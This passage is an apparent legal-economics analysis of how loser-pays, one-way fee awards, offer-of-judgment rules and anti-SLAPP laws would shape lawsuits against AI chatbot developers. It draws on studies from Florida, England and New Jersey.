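Loser-pays has no such effect if the parties agree on her chance of winning and disagree only about the size of the award. It also gives both sides a reason to spend more, which makes settling more attractive. The developer in the example thinks it has a 65% chance of recovering each extra dollar it spends on lawyers, so it expects that dollar to cost it only 35 cents. In a 1987 simulation, Katz estimated that switching to loser-pays would increase spending per case by about 125%. In the example, an increase of only 13% would restore a settlement range. Economists who later simulated the combined effect disagreed about whether trials would become more or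 less common.

Real loser-pays rules are milder than the model, because courts make the loser pay only the winner's reasonable costs. In British patent cases, the winner generally recovers half to two-thirds of what it spent, according to *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021).

### Weak claims and strong claims

Loser-pays has a clearer effect on which claims people bring. If both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 20%, a trial is worth $1m to her under the American rule (0.20 × $10m − $1m) but minus $0.4m under loser-pays (0.20 × $10m − 0.80 × $3m). She would do better to drop the claim, and a developer that knows this has little reason to offer her anything. The minimum chance of winning that makes a trial worthwhile for her rises from 10% to 23%.

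Loser-pays makes a strong claim worth more. If both sides agree that the plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning, a trial is worth $7.4m to her under loser-pays and $7m under the American rule. Helland and Yoon (2014) derive the threshold in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*. When the two sides agree on her chance, she gains from loser-pays only if that chance exceeds the defendant's share of the combined costs. The developer spends $2m of the $3m here, so she needs a chance above 67%. If it spent $9m against her $1m, she would need a chance above 90%, although a court might well refuse to make her pay all of a bill that size.

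That is a serious drawback in a new field of law. With no verdict yet against a chatbot company, a careful lawyer would have put the chance of winning most of the early suits well below 67%. Katz points out that a suit with a low chance of success can still be worthwhile if it clarifies the law. Under a full loser-pays rule, the first families to sue would have had to pay the company's legal fees if they lost, even if their suits clarified the law.

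### A bereaved family and a rich company

The calculations so far assume that each side cares only about the average outcome. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would take a smaller certain sum over a gamble with a higher average. Under the American rule, a family with a contingency-fee lawyer risks little money. Under loser-pays, the same family could owe the developer $2m, which is more than most families own.

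If the family would accept $500,000 less than its $4.8m minimum to avoid that risk, its minimum falls to $4.3m. The developer would pay up to $4.55m, so the case settles after all. Any discount above $250,000 would also allow a settlement. But if the two sides split the difference evenly, the family gets about $4.4m, compared with $5.25m under the American rule. A company that faces dozens of suits can average its wins and losses, so it does not need to pay extra to avoid the risk. Risk aversion can therefore reverse the prediction that loser-pays prevents settlements, but at the family's expense.

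A 1988 laboratory experiment by Coursey and Stanley, which Katz describes, fits this account. Students at the University of Wyoming bargained over tokens, and pairs that failed to agree faced a random draw and a fine. Pairs settled more often when the loser of the draw paid the whole fine than when the two students split it. The students knew the odds, so the experiment left out the optimism and private information that make settlement harder in real cases.

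The family could pass the risk to an insurer or its own lawyers. *Greater Justice, Lower Cost* (Gryphon, 2008), a proposal for an American loser-pays rule from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends insurance against the winner's bill and a cap on the fees a winner can recover. Gryphon writes that in countries with loser-pays rules, plaintiffs can buy this insurance when they file, and the lawyer advances the premium. A law firm working on a contingency fee could also agree to pay the other side's costs. However, the more risk the lawyer or insurer takes, the less the rule discourages weak claims. *Legal Fees, Cost-Shifting Rules and Litigation* (2021) reports an experiment in which combining contingency fees with loser-pays gave lawyers the strongest incentive to work hard but also increased frivolous suits.

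A family with no savings risks less by suing, because the developer could not collect its legal fees if it won. For that family, loser-pays works much like a one-way fee award, in which the developer pays the family's fees if it loses but the family doesn't pay the developer's. The rule is hardest on people who have a house and some savings to lose.

### Florida's experiment with malpractice suits

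The best evidence on loser-pays comes from Florida. Its legislature adopted the rule for malpractice suits over injuries after July 1980, at the urging of doctors who wanted to discourage weak suits. It repealed the rule in 1985, restoring the American rule for injuries after October of that year. The statute excused insolvent losers from paying. Malpractice insurers had to report every closed claim to the state, including those that patients dropped, so researchers could follow claims that never reached a court.

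In a 1990 article, James Hughes and Edward Snyder found that patients dropped 54% of claims under loser-pays and 44% under the American rule. The dropped claims were often the kind that would otherwise have gone to trial, so trials became rarer overall, even though a claim with given characteristics was more likely to be tried. Under loser-pays, defendants spent about $13,200 more on each tried case and $7,600 more on each settled one, in 1980 dollars, and total legal spending rose. In *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (1995), Hughes and Snyder found that patients' success rate at trial roughly doubled under loser-pays, from 11% to 22%. The average judgment, counting defeats as zero, rose from $25,190 to $69,390, and out-of-court settlements were larger too. They concluded that loser-pays had improved the quality of the claims that remained.

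The selection effect could distort these comparisons. Hughes and Snyder corrected for it with a standard statistical method that depends on strong assumptions about how cases are sorted. Helland and Yoon instead calculated the largest possible distortion in a draft of their 2017 article.

Helland and Yoon used claims that patients filed in court and that closed between 1976 and 1989. Some patients had tried to choose which rule applied to them by timing their filings. Among people injured in 1984, filings jumped in August and September 1985, just before loser-pays ended, and there was a smaller rush before it began in 1980. They therefore excluded claims whose injury and filing dates fell under different rules, along with injuries from the year before each change. That left 3,589 claims under loser-pays and 2,414 under the American rule.

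Among claims that patients did not drop, 26% went to trial under loser-pays and 21% under the American rule. If loser-pays only pushes cases towards trial, about a fifth of the loser-pays trials were cases that would otherwise have settled. Nobody can tell which ones, so Helland and Yoon removed the highest fifth of the loser-pays awards, then the lowest fifth instead, and compared each result with awards under the American rule. They treated settlements in a similar way.

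The median award, in 2011 dollars, was $225,071 under the American rule and between $334,639 and $685,172 under loser-pays, so it was higher even at the low end of that range. The average award may have risen or fallen. The average settlement was $321,401 under loser-pays and at most $268,186 under the American rule. Most of that increase came from the largest settlements, and the median settlement hardly changed.

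| Outcome under loser-pays | Hughes and Snyder | Helland and Yoon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims dropped | Rose from 44% to 54% | Fell from 36% to 33% |
| Patients' success rate at trial | Rose from 11% to 22% | Rose from 17% to 25% |
| Awards at trial | Average rose | Median rose; average uncertain |
| Settlements | Average rose | Average rose, but only if the rule did not affect which claims patients dropped |
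| Defendants' legal costs | Rose | No clear change |

The settlement result is less certain than the trial result. When Helland and Yoon allowed for the possibility that loser-pays also changed which claims patients dropped, the range of possible effects on settlements widened to include zero, but the increase in the median trial award remained. Their method also assumes that loser-pays never causes a case to settle that would otherwise have been tried. But it might lead a risk-averse patient to settle, so even the trial result depends on risk aversion having fairly little effect.

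The doctors who had asked for the rule then campaigned against it. The Florida Medical Association complained that it had sharply increased legal spending. In 1983, a multimillion-dollar award of a patient's legal fees against one doctor made national headlines. Doctors had expected to collect fees from patients who lost, but the statute excused losers who could not pay, and doctors and their insurers always could. The rule also made it more expensive for doctors to lose to patients with strong claims.

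An AI developer that lobbied for loser-pays might have the same experience. The finding that strong claims gain value should carry over, because it follows from simple arithmetic and held up under the stricter test. The effect on settlement may be larger in AI cases. Malpractice lawyers and insurers had many past verdicts to guide them, while the sides in a chatbot case have none and may disagree much more about the likely outcome. None of the Florida studies measured whether doctors became more candid with patients about risk.

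### Alaska and England

Gryphon notes that injury and other tort suits make up only 5% of civil cases in Alaska, half the national average. This is weak evidence that loser-pays deters such suits, because the share would also be low if Alaskans brought an unusual number of divorce or debt cases. Alaska also has only a partial loser-pays rule.

The English evidence is sounder, though it concerns intellectual property. In 2010, one of the two courts that hear such cases in England and Wales capped the costs a winner could recover at £50,000. The other, part of the High Court, kept the full loser-pays rule. Helmers and colleagues used more than 2,000 case files from 2007 to 2013 to compare the two courts before and after the change. They also compared patent cases, which are expensive enough for the cap to matter, with cheaper kinds of case.

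Patent filings rose after the cap. Smaller plaintiffs won less often and settled more often, and larger plaintiffs spent less. This is roughly the reverse of the Florida result. Weakening loser-pays brought in more claims, probably including weaker ones, and made settlement easier for small plaintiffs. The court also streamlined its procedure in 2010, which may have attracted some of the new cases. Both sides are often businesses, so the study is weak evidence of how a grieving parent would respond to the same risk.

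### Do defendants take more care?

Loser-pays could in theory make companies more careful, but Katz concludes that the effect is ambiguous once models include court errors. Under the American rule, a developer escapes responsibility for any harm that costs more to prove than the claim is worth. If courts never made mistakes and the loser always paid, every victim could afford to sue, and the developer would bear the full cost of the harm it caused.

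Massenot, Maraki and Thöni tested the idea in a laboratory game (*Litigation Spending and Care under the English and American Rules*, 2021). One player, the defendant, could pay for precautions that made harm to the other player less likely. If harm occurred, the two went to court, where spending more improved a player's chance of winning. Players spent more on litigation under loser-pays, and defendants took more precautions to stay out of court.

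An earlier version of the study, *Legal compliance and litigation spending under the English and American rule* (2016), reports that defendants were significantly more compliant under loser-pays only when settlement was impossible. This is probably because a defendant who expects to settle has less to fear from an expensive trial. Settlement rates did not differ significantly between the two rules, for strong cases or for weak ones. Few real lawsuits reach a verdict, so they resemble the version with settlement, and the experiment gives little support to the idea that loser-pays would make AI developers more careful. A real developer also has far more at stake than a laboratory player, including its reputation.

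### One-way fee awards

The AI LEAD Act and California's SB 243 both use the one-way form. Under it, the plaintiff in the example would pay her own $1m in legal fees if she lost and nothing if she won. The least she would accept rises to (0.60 × $10m) − (0.40 × $1m) = $5.6m. The developer always pays its own $2m and would also pay her $1m if it lost, so the most it would pay to settle is (0.35 × $11m) + $2m = $5.85m. The settlement range is half as wide as under the American rule, but settling at its midpoint would give the plaintiff about $5.7m, nearly $500,000 more.

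| In the example | American rule | Loser-pays rule | One-way fee award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least the plaintiff would accept | $5m | $4.8m | $5.6m |
| Most the developer would pay | $5.5m | $4.55m | $5.85m |
| Largest gap in estimates that allows a settlement | 30 points | 23 points | 27 points |
| Value of a trial to her at an agreed 20% chance | $1m | −$0.4m | $1.2m |
| Value of a trial to her at an agreed 80% chance | $7m | $7.4m | $7.8m |

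A one-way award increases the value of every claim, so it does not screen out weak ones. The user who lost $3,000 through a chatbot's bad tax advice lost too little to sue over alone under the American rule. If a trial would cost her $20,000 and the developer $30,000, she would need a 94% chance of winning to justify suing under loser-pays, because losing would cost her $50,000. With a one-way award she would need 87%. A fee award alone therefore helps people with small claims only if they are nearly certain to win, which is why statutes such as SB 243 combine it with a minimum sum per violation.

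Evidence on one-way awards is thin. Schwab and Eisenberg (1988), as Katz reports, studied a 1976 federal statute that gave fees to winning plaintiffs in suits over violations of constitutional rights. After the statute, trials became more common relative to other federal civil cases, and plaintiffs won a smaller share of them. The number of suits showed little sign of rising. This pattern is consistent with plaintiffs bargaining harder once the other side might have to pay their lawyers. Schwab and Eisenberg regarded their results as tentative, partly because some courts had awarded such fees before the statute. Hylton (1993) simulated several rules and found that a one-way award produced the most compliance with the law and the least litigation. Katz warns that this result depends on the model's assumptions, including that victims cannot reduce the risk by taking care.

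England has moved injury cases in this direction. Since 2013, a person who loses an injury claim there has generally not had to pay the defendant's costs, unless she was dishonest or her claim had no reasonable grounds. A family suing in London over a death they blame on a chatbot would therefore face much less risk than the term "English rule" suggests.

### Changing course before judgment

A one-way award is worth less if the defendant can avoid it by giving in at the last moment. The US Supreme Court made this possible in *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001). A company that ran care homes had challenged a state safety requirement, and the state repealed it before the court ruled. The company asked for its legal fees, arguing that its suit had prompted the repeal. The justices refused by five votes to four, holding that a statute that awards fees to the "prevailing party"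 requires a plaintiff to obtain a judgment or a settlement that a court has made into an order. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Court also denied fees to plaintiffs who had won a temporary order before the state repealed the law they were challenging.

The *Buckhannon* majority dismissed as speculative the worry that defendants would give in just to avoid paying fees. *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights* (2007), by Catherine Albiston and Laura Beth Nielsen, tested this with a national survey of public-interest law organisations. Some reported that defendants did give in to avoid fees, that settling had become harder and that lawyers had become less willing to take such cases. Groups that brought large cases against government bodies were the most affected. The respondents were giving their impressions and had lost income because of the ruling, so the survey shows that defendants use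 this tactic but not how often.

The tactic does not work against a claim for damages, because changing a product does not compensate someone it has already hurt. Redesigning ChatGPT would not end the Raine family's suit, but a developer could end a suit that asked only for a court order to correct a false safety claim by correcting the claim itself. If an advocacy group spent $500,000 on such a case and the developer rewrote its website the week before the ruling, the public would have a more accurate statement, but the group would not recover the money it had paid its lawyers. Other groups would then be less willing to challenge the next false claim.

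California's courts take a different view of state law. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), buyers sued because the company had advertised a pickup truck as able to tow 6,400 pounds when it could tow only 2,000. The company offered to take the trucks back. The state supreme court held that plaintiffs could recover fees if their suit had merit and had prompted the defendant to change its conduct, provided they had first made a reasonable attempt to settle. A group that sued under California law and forced an AI developer to correct a safety claim could rely on that ruling. The AI LEAD Act omits the phrase "prevailing party", so a court might allow fees in similar circumstances, but plaintiffs would be much safer if the bill explicitly allowed them.

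### Fee awards to defendants who were sued over speech

California also has a rule that favours defendants. Its anti-SLAPP law (short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation") is meant to stop people from using lawsuits to silence critics. A defendant can ask the judge to strike out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show, usually without discovery, that she has enough evidence to win. If she fails, she must pay the defendant's legal fees for the motion. She recovers her own fees only if the motion was frivolous.

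AI companies have already tried to use anti-SLAPP laws. Reface is an app that uses AI to put a user's face on a celebrity's body. Kyland Young, a reality television contestant, sued its maker for using his likeness without permission. The company filed an anti-SLAPP motion, which a federal judge rejected in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site with an AI image generator, filed an anti-SLAPP motion against artists who had sued it. In 2023 the judge dismissed most of the artists' claims on other grounds and put off deciding the motion. No court appears to have ruled on such a motion in the suits over deaths and injuries.

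A chatbot developer could argue that a suit over what its product told a user is a suit over speech. The plaintiff would answer that she is suing over the product's design, an argument that partly succeeded in Garcia's case in Florida. In California, a motion to strike the suit on speech grounds would normally suspend discovery while the judge considered it, so the developer would gain time even if it lost the motion.

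The law is much less useful for defending a false advertisement, because it excludes most claims against a seller over factual statements it made to promote its own product. It usually would not protect a statement on a sales page that a chatbot is safe for children. It would probably protect a developer's testimony to a legislature about the same chatbot, and whether it would protect a technical safety report could be argued either way.

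Outside critics gain more from the anti-SLAPP law than developers do. A researcher sued by a developer for publishing tests that contradict its safety claims could file an anti-SLAPP motion and, if it succeeded, recover her legal fees. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco used the law to throw out state-law claims that X, Elon Musk's social media company, had brought against a group that published research on hate speech on its site. Researchers who can defend themselves cheaply are more likely to publish results that a developer doesn't want made public.

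### What an inaccurate safety claim would cost

By the same arithmetic, fee-shifting makes a false statement more expensive. Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot will not discuss methods of suicide, although its own tests show that it often does. Once the tests come out, both sides raise their estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning from 35% to 60%. The false claim then adds $2.5m to the developer's expected cost under the American rule (0.25 × $10m), $2.75m with a one-way award and $3.25m under loser-pays.

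A loser-pays rule appears to punish a developer's false safety claim most, but only if the injured person sues. If the rule deterred more than about 23% of families with such cases from suing, the developer's total expected penalty would be lower than under the American rule. A one-way award, which only a winning plaintiff can collect, adds less to the penalty in each case but doesn't deter anyone from suing. When losses are small, it can add much more by making some suits worth filing.

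Loser-pays also gives the largest reward for accuracy, at least on paper. If an honest warning cut a plaintiff's chance of winning from 35% to 20%, the developer would save $1.5m under the American rule, $1.65m with a one-way award and $1.95m under loser-pays. The extra saving under loser-pays depends partly on collecting $2m from a losing plaintiff, and an ordinary family usually could not pay that much.

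Both forms of fee-shifting make it more important to settle early. Once each side in the example has spent half its budget, the two sides can settle under the American rule if their estimates differ by no more than 15 points. The limit is about 14 points with a one-way award and about 12 under loser-pays.

The pressure to settle is greatest when a one-way fee award applies to a small claim. The earlier SB 243 example had a $4,000 claim and a lawyer charging $400 an hour. An operator that settled after ten hours of that lawyer's work would pay about $8,000, including the fee. If it fought and lost, it would pay $64,000 plus its own lawyers' fees. Unless it is confident of winning, its cheapest course is to settle at once, before the family's lawyer has requested any internal documents.

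## What does refusing a formal settlement offer cost?

An offer of judgment is a formal settlement offer that sets the sum the other side has to beat at trial. A side that refuses the offer and fails to beat it may have to pay a few thousand dollars for transcripts or most of the opponent's legal bill, depending on the court.

### Three rules compared

In the US federal courts, Rule 68 allows only the defending party to make a formal offer, so an injured user suing a developer cannot make one. The developer must serve the offer at least 14 days before the date set for trial, according to Justia's *Rule 68. Offer of Judgment* (2022), and the plaintiff has 14 days to accept. If she refuses and her judgment is no better than the offer, she pays the costs that arose after the offer was made.

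Those costs are usually limited to items such as docket and printing fees. Baker and Yoon (2006), in *Offer-of-Judgment Rules and Civil Litigation*, call them trivial in most cases and note that lawyers report the rule has little effect on how they handle a suit. Rule 68 matters more when a statute treats lawyers' fees as costs, because the *Marek* ruling then stops the plaintiff from recovering the fees she incurs after the offer. The rule doesn't apply if she loses outright, as the Supreme Court held in *Delta Air Lines v. August* (1981).

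Section 998 of California's Code of Civil Procedure applies to the coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. Either side can make a settlement offer until ten days before trial, and the other has 30 days to accept. According to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 998*, a plaintiff who refuses an offer and does no better than its terms cannot recover her court costs from after the offer and must pay the developer's costs from that period. The judge can also order her to pay a reasonable sum for the developer's expert witnesses. A developer that refuses a plaintiff's offer and does no better than its terms may have to pay for her experts.

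Expert bills can make it expensive to refuse an offer under the California rule. Fong (2025), in *California Code of Civil Procedure Section 998*, gives the example of a plaintiff who claims $950,000 and wins $375,000, but ends up owing the defendant $18,000 because she refused an offer. The refusal cost her $393,000. Suits over chatbots need psychiatrists to testify about causation and engineers about design, so their expert bills will probably be large. Section 998 does not apply when the state attorney general sues as a public prosecutor, so the state could refuse any offer in a suit to enforce SB 53 without this risk.

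Florida's section 768.79 goes further by shifting lawyers' fees. If a plaintiff does not accept a developer's offer within 30 days and then loses, or wins a judgment at least 25% below the offer, the developer can recover its later costs and reasonable lawyers' fees (Florida Senate, *Offer of judgment and demand for judgment*, 2024). The court subtracts this sum from her award. A plaintiff can recover the same costs and fees if the developer refuses her offer and her judgment is at least 25% above it, according to JD Supra's *50 State Survey*.

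Suppose a developer offers $4m, the plaintiff refuses and the jury awards her $3m, exactly 25% less. After making the offer, the developer spent $1.25m on lawyers, $300,000 on experts and $50,000 on court costs.

| | Federal Rule 68 | California section 998 | Florida section 768.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make an offer | Defending party only | Either side | Either side |
| Time to accept | 14 days | 30 days | 30 days |
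| Margin by which the judgment must differ from the offer | None | None | 25% |
| What a plaintiff who refuses may owe | Later court costs | Later court costs, plus experts if the judge agrees | Later costs and lawyers' fees |
| Her bill in the example | $50,000 | Up to $350,000 | Up to $1.6m |

Most states' rules are closer to the federal end of the table. A 1997 survey that Baker and Yoon cite counted 42 states with an offer rule, and 30 of those states had modelled theirs on Rule 68.

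### Who gains from an offer

Take the running example of a $10m claim under a Florida-type rule. The plaintiff offers to settle for $5m and the developer refuses, as Tesla refused a $60m offer in a Florida crash case that it went on to lose. She then spends $0.8m of her $1m budget. If the jury awards her $6.25m or more, the developer owes her that $0.8m too. The least she would now accept is:

0.60 × ($10m + $0.8m) − $1m = $5.48m

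The most the developer would pay is:

0.35 × ($10m + $0.8m) + $2m = $5.78m

Under the American rule the settlement range was $5m to $5.5m. The range is now narrower, so a settlement is slightly less likely. But an even split gives the plaintiff $5.63m instead of $5.25m, and making the offer cost her almost nothing.

She would have had the same advantage with an offer of up to $8m, because $10m is 25% more than $8m. Her lower offer could also have protected her if the jury had awarded less than $10m. An offer of $9m would have given her the advantage only if the jury had awarded at least $11.25m.

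The developer can also make a formal offer. If the plaintiff refuses it and the jury then finds for the developer, she owes the developer the $1.6m it has spent since the offer. The least she would accept to settle falls to $4.36m and the most the developer would pay falls to $4.46m, so an even split gives her $4.41m. The developer gains more from its offer than she does from hers because it spends more and expects to win.

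If both sides make offers, the rule works like loser-pays for all later costs. Her minimum is then $4.84m and the developer's maximum is $4.74m, so the case goes to trial. This fits a theoretical result from Spier (1994), which Baker and Yoon describe. An offer rule discourages settlement when the parties disagree only about liability, and encourages it when they disagree only about damages. Someone arguing only about the amount can avoid the penalty by moving towards the likely award, but that does not help when the verdict will be all or nothing. The chatbot suits are mostly about liability, so the rule is more likely to change the settlement amount than to produce a settlement.

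In a California personal injury case, a plaintiff who wins more than she offered to accept in a settlement the defendant refused also receives interest at 10% a year, according to the Daily Journal's *Warning some cost shifting may occur*. If the jury awarded $10m two years after the offer, the interest would be about $2m. The lowest settlement the plaintiff would accept and the highest the developer would pay would both be $6.2m. Refusing can therefore cost a developer more in California than in Florida, even though California does not shift lawyers' fees.

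Refusing a plaintiff's offer also costs a developer more if it knows that its files are damaging. Using the earlier assumption that the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning against a developer with damaging safety tests and a 30% chance against one with clean tests, refusing under the Florida-type rule adds $480,000 to the first developer's expected bill and $240,000 to the second's. That difference is probably too small to change many decisions on a $10m claim.

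### Refusing an offer and settling later

In California, a refused offer can matter even if the case never reaches a jury. Oscar and Audrey Madrigal sued Hyundai over a faulty car under a consumer law that makes the manufacturer pay a winning buyer's lawyers. Hyundai made two formal offers, the second for $55,556.70 plus fees, and the couple let both expire. About 18 months later, on the first day set for trial, the judge tentatively ruled against them on some of their evidence and damages. The couple then settled for $39,000 without either side mentioning the refused offers, and kept the right to ask the court for their costs.

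The couple in *Madrigal v. Hyundai Motor America* asked for about $228,000 in fees and costs, and the trial judge awarded about $102,000. Hyundai argued that it owed at most $622.95 because the couple had settled for less than it had offered. Corrigan (2025) held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that section 998 applies by default when a plaintiff refuses an offer and later settles for less, though the parties can agree in the settlement to divide costs differently. The case went back to the trial court, which still had to decide whether Hyundai's offer was valid and better than the settlement.

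The couple argued that plaintiffs need room to change their minds, for example because discovery may turn up facts that hurt their case. Corrigan answered that the statute deliberately puts that risk on the person who refuses an offer. She accepted that the ruling might encourage later negotiations in some cases and discourage them in others.

Suppose a family refuses a developer's early offer of $5m because it wants to see the developer's files. The files prove less damaging than the family hoped, and it is now willing to settle for $4m. Unless the settlement agreement specifies who pays costs, the family could owe the developer's court costs since the offer, and perhaps its expert bills. A careful lawyer for the family would insist that each side pay its own costs. The developer could ask for something in return, such as a promise of secrecy.

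Courts sometimes excuse a party for refusing a very early offer. In *Licudine v. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (2019), a California appeals court refused to penalise a hospital for rejecting an offer made before the hospital had enough information to assess it. A family could make the same argument about an offer made before the family had seen any of the developer's safety tests.

Early offers could badly weaken SB 243, the companion chatbot law. In the earlier example, a family won $4,000 and its lawyer recovered $60,000 for 150 hours of work. Suppose the operator had offered $5,000 plus fees to date when the lawyer had worked ten hours. If courts treat SB 243 fees as they treat fees under the car law, a family that refused and then won $4,000 would recover fees for only those ten hours, also $4,000. The lawyer would go unpaid for the other 140 hours, apart from any share of the family's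 award. Few lawyers would advise refusing, even if the family mainly wanted to find out why the chatbot had failed.

### Evidence from New Jersey and the laboratory

New Jersey lets both sides make offers, and a party that refuses one must pay the other side's lawyers' fees if the judgment is more than 20% worse for it than the offer. Until September 1994, a $750 cap on those fees made the rule nearly useless. The state's supreme court then removed the cap, and Baker and Yoon used the change to test the effect of a strong offer rule. They used a large insurer's records of 41,545 suits filed between 1992 and April 1997, mostly over car accidents and home insurance claims. They compared New Jersey with Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, New York and Pennsylvania, which did not change their rules.

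After the change, the length of New Jersey suits fell by 2.3 months, or about 7%, relative to suits in the other states. The insurer's legal fees fell by $1,173 per suit, or about 20%. There was no statistically significant change in its payments to plaintiffs or in the settlement rate, which was already about 99% in New Jersey.

The finding on fees is weaker than the one on duration. Without an adjustment for the type of claim, the saving in fees was $825 and not statistically significant. The records also do not show whether anyone made a formal offer or what plaintiffs paid their own lawyers.

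The rule had its clearest effects on small cases. Suits that ended with a payment of $1 to $7,500 became 4.6 months shorter relative to the other states. For payments above $25,000 the difference was 0.7 months, which could easily be due to chance. Baker and Yoon expected this because legal fees grow more slowly than awards, so the threat of paying them matters less in a large case. The insurer's fees were about 9% of its average payment in the top group and 35% in the group below. A developer that spends $2m to defend a $10m claim is between the two, at 20%. The effect on a chatbot suit might therefore be somewhat larger than in New Jersey's biggest cases, but there is little reason to expect a dramatic one.

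Experiments suggest that Rule 68 moves money towards defendants. Anderson and Rowe (1995), whose results Baker and Yoon report, estimated that the rule would cut the minimum plaintiffs would accept by 7% and the maximum defendants would pay by 14%. In the running example, this would shrink the settlement range to between $4.65m and $4.73m. Main and Park (2002) found that offer rules had no significant effect on whether people settled. *Experiments on the Effects of Cost Shifting, Court Costs, and Discovery* reports that earlier research found one-way rules less effective than two-way rules.

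### Early offers in malpractice cases

Some reformers want to make refusal much riskier. In 1982 the law professor Jeffrey O'Connell proposed an "early offer" rule for injury claims. Its current form would let a defendant offer to pay a patient's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, plus her lawyer's fees. The offer would include nothing for pain and suffering, except perhaps a fixed minimum. A patient who refused would have to prove gross negligence beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard of proof for a criminal conviction (Black, Hyman and Silver 2010, *O'Connell Early Settlement Offers*).

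*An Empirical Assessment of Early Offer Reform for Medical Malpractice*, by Hersch, Viscusi and O'Connell, used closed claims from Texas, supplemented with data from Florida, to estimate that the reform would get patients their money two years sooner and cut litigation costs by $100,000 to $200,000 per claim. O'Connell and his co-authors put the reduction in both payouts and defence costs at around 70%.

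In *The Effects of “Early Offers” in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2009), Black, Hyman and Silver simulated the same proposal on Texas claims closed between 1988 and 2005 and found much smaller savings. Defendants would make early offers in 72% of cases. Payouts would fall by 16% in cases that now go to trial and by 20% in cases that now settle, and defence costs would fall by about 13%.

Both teams used Texas data, so the gap comes mainly from their assumptions. Hersch and colleagues estimated that non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, made up about two-thirds of payments. Black and colleagues put the share at 40% in tried cases and 52% in settled ones, which leaves less for a defendant to save. They also objected that Hersch's team had treated liability as certain. A defendant with a good chance of winning already settles for less than the full damages, so it would save less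 by offering to pay all the economic losses. Black and colleagues also did not think lawyers would take these cases for 10% of the economic damages, as Hersch's team assumed.

Black and colleagues' estimates seem more realistic, though their simulation leaves out any change in which claims patients bring. It shows that elderly patients and the families of patients who died would lose most, because their economic losses are small. The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot would be in the same position. If $200,000 of a $10m claim were economic loss, the developer could offer $200,000 plus a $20,000 fee before discovery began. Hardly any family could risk refusing, so the case would end before anyone outside the company had seen its safety tests.

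### Suits that ask for a design change

Families suing AI developers often want changes to the product as well as compensation. In Florida, asking for a court order can take a suit outside the offer rule. Arnetta Haywood asked a court to set aside a will and some gifts, and also claimed damages. Brenda Cornelius, who had received the gifts, offered her $1,000 to settle the damages claim alone. Haywood refused and won nothing. In *Brenda Cornelius v. Arnetta Haywood, Individually* (Levine, 2025), a Florida appeals court still held that Cornelius could not recover her lawyers' fees, because section 768.79 covers only a "civil action for damages" and gives courts no way to compare a sum of money with a court order.

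A plaintiff who seeks both $10m and an order to add age checks therefore could not shift fees with her own offer, but the developer could not use an offer against her either. Whether she gains depends on the strength of her case. If both sides agree that she has an 80% chance of winning, her own offer would be worth $640,000 to her on average and the developer's would cost her $320,000, so asking for age checks would leave her $320,000 worse off. At an agreed 20% chance, it would leave her $1.12m better off. The rule thus discourages plaintiffs with strong cases from seeking a safer design and encourages those with weak cases to seek one.

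The request for a court order has to be genuine. Courts still apply the rule if the "true relief" a plaintiff seeks is money, for example when she mentions an order in her complaint but does nothing to obtain it.

### A $500 offer and a $740,710 bill

In *Grayson v. No Labels, Inc* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit upheld an award of $740,710 in lawyers' fees against a plaintiff who had refused a $500 settlement offer. Alan Grayson had sued the political organisation No Labels and others for defamation in Florida, and the defendants offered him the $500 to drop every claim against them. They won without a trial and asked for $1,173,346 in fees, of which the district court awarded $740,710. On appeal, Grayson argued that the offer was not made in good faith. The appeals court disagreed, because a token offer is valid if the defendant reasonably believes that it faces almost no liability. It took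 the defendants' victory as evidence that they had good reason to believe this.

A chatbot company could make the same offer to every family that sues it in Florida, in state or federal court. A family that refused and then lost could owe most of the company's legal costs. In the running example, where both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 20%, a trial is worth $1m to the plaintiff under the American rule but minus $280,000 after a refused $500 offer. A defendant that expects to win can therefore use a $500 offer to turn the American rule into a loser-pays rule that works only in its favour, unless the plaintiff also makes an offer.

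The judge has some power to reduce the bill. According to FindLaw's *Offer of judgment and demand for judgment* (2025), the factors a judge considers include whether the suit was a test case of far-reaching importance to other people, and whether the party that made the offer unreasonably refused to provide information needed to evaluate it. An early chatbot suit could well qualify as a test case. The second factor gives a developer a reason to share its safety tests along with its offer, because a judge might otherwise reduce the fees it recovers. But these factors affect only the amount, and a family deciding whether to refuse cannot know how a judge will apply them.

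### Can a formal offer be secret?

A developer that makes a formal offer conditional on secrecy may be unable to shift its costs to a plaintiff who refuses. In California, John Barella sued a bank over an internal email that called him a "slime-ball" and linked him to a fraud. The bank offered him $25,000 if he kept the settlement confidential. He refused, and the jury awarded him $10,000. The bank then claimed $183,538 in costs under section 998, including $128,162 for experts. In *Barella v. Exchange Bank* (Rivera, 2000), an appeals court held that the offer could not shift costs, because no judge can put a price on a plaintiff's chance to clear his name in public. Otherwise, a defendant could inflate its offer and force the plaintiff to choose between silence and a large bill.

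The ruling covers only defamation suits and leaves open whether a defendant may keep just the amount secret. But Rivera also mentioned plaintiffs whose main aim is to expose a health or safety concern, and the same reasoning would fit a parent who wants other parents warned about a chatbot. Stewart (2021), in *Top 10 Dos and Don'ts*, advises California lawyers that a confidentiality clause will invalidate any section 998 offer. Florida's ban is broader. Since July 2022, the Supreme Court of Florida's order *In Re* (2022) has excluded almost all non-monetary terms from formal offers. Rumberger Kirk's *The Road to Alignment* points out that this rules out confidentiality agreements.

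Acceptance usually makes the terms public. In California, the accepted offer goes into the court file and the clerk enters judgment. Under Rule 68, either party may file the accepted offer. The Florida Rules of Civil Procedure's *Proposals for Settlement* (2026) keeps a proposal out of the file unless a party needs it to enforce the rule, although section 768.79 also permits filing once the other side accepts. Refused offers usually become public only when the parties later argue over costs, as the $500 offer to Grayson did. Even then, the file shows the amount offered but none of the developer's internal documents.

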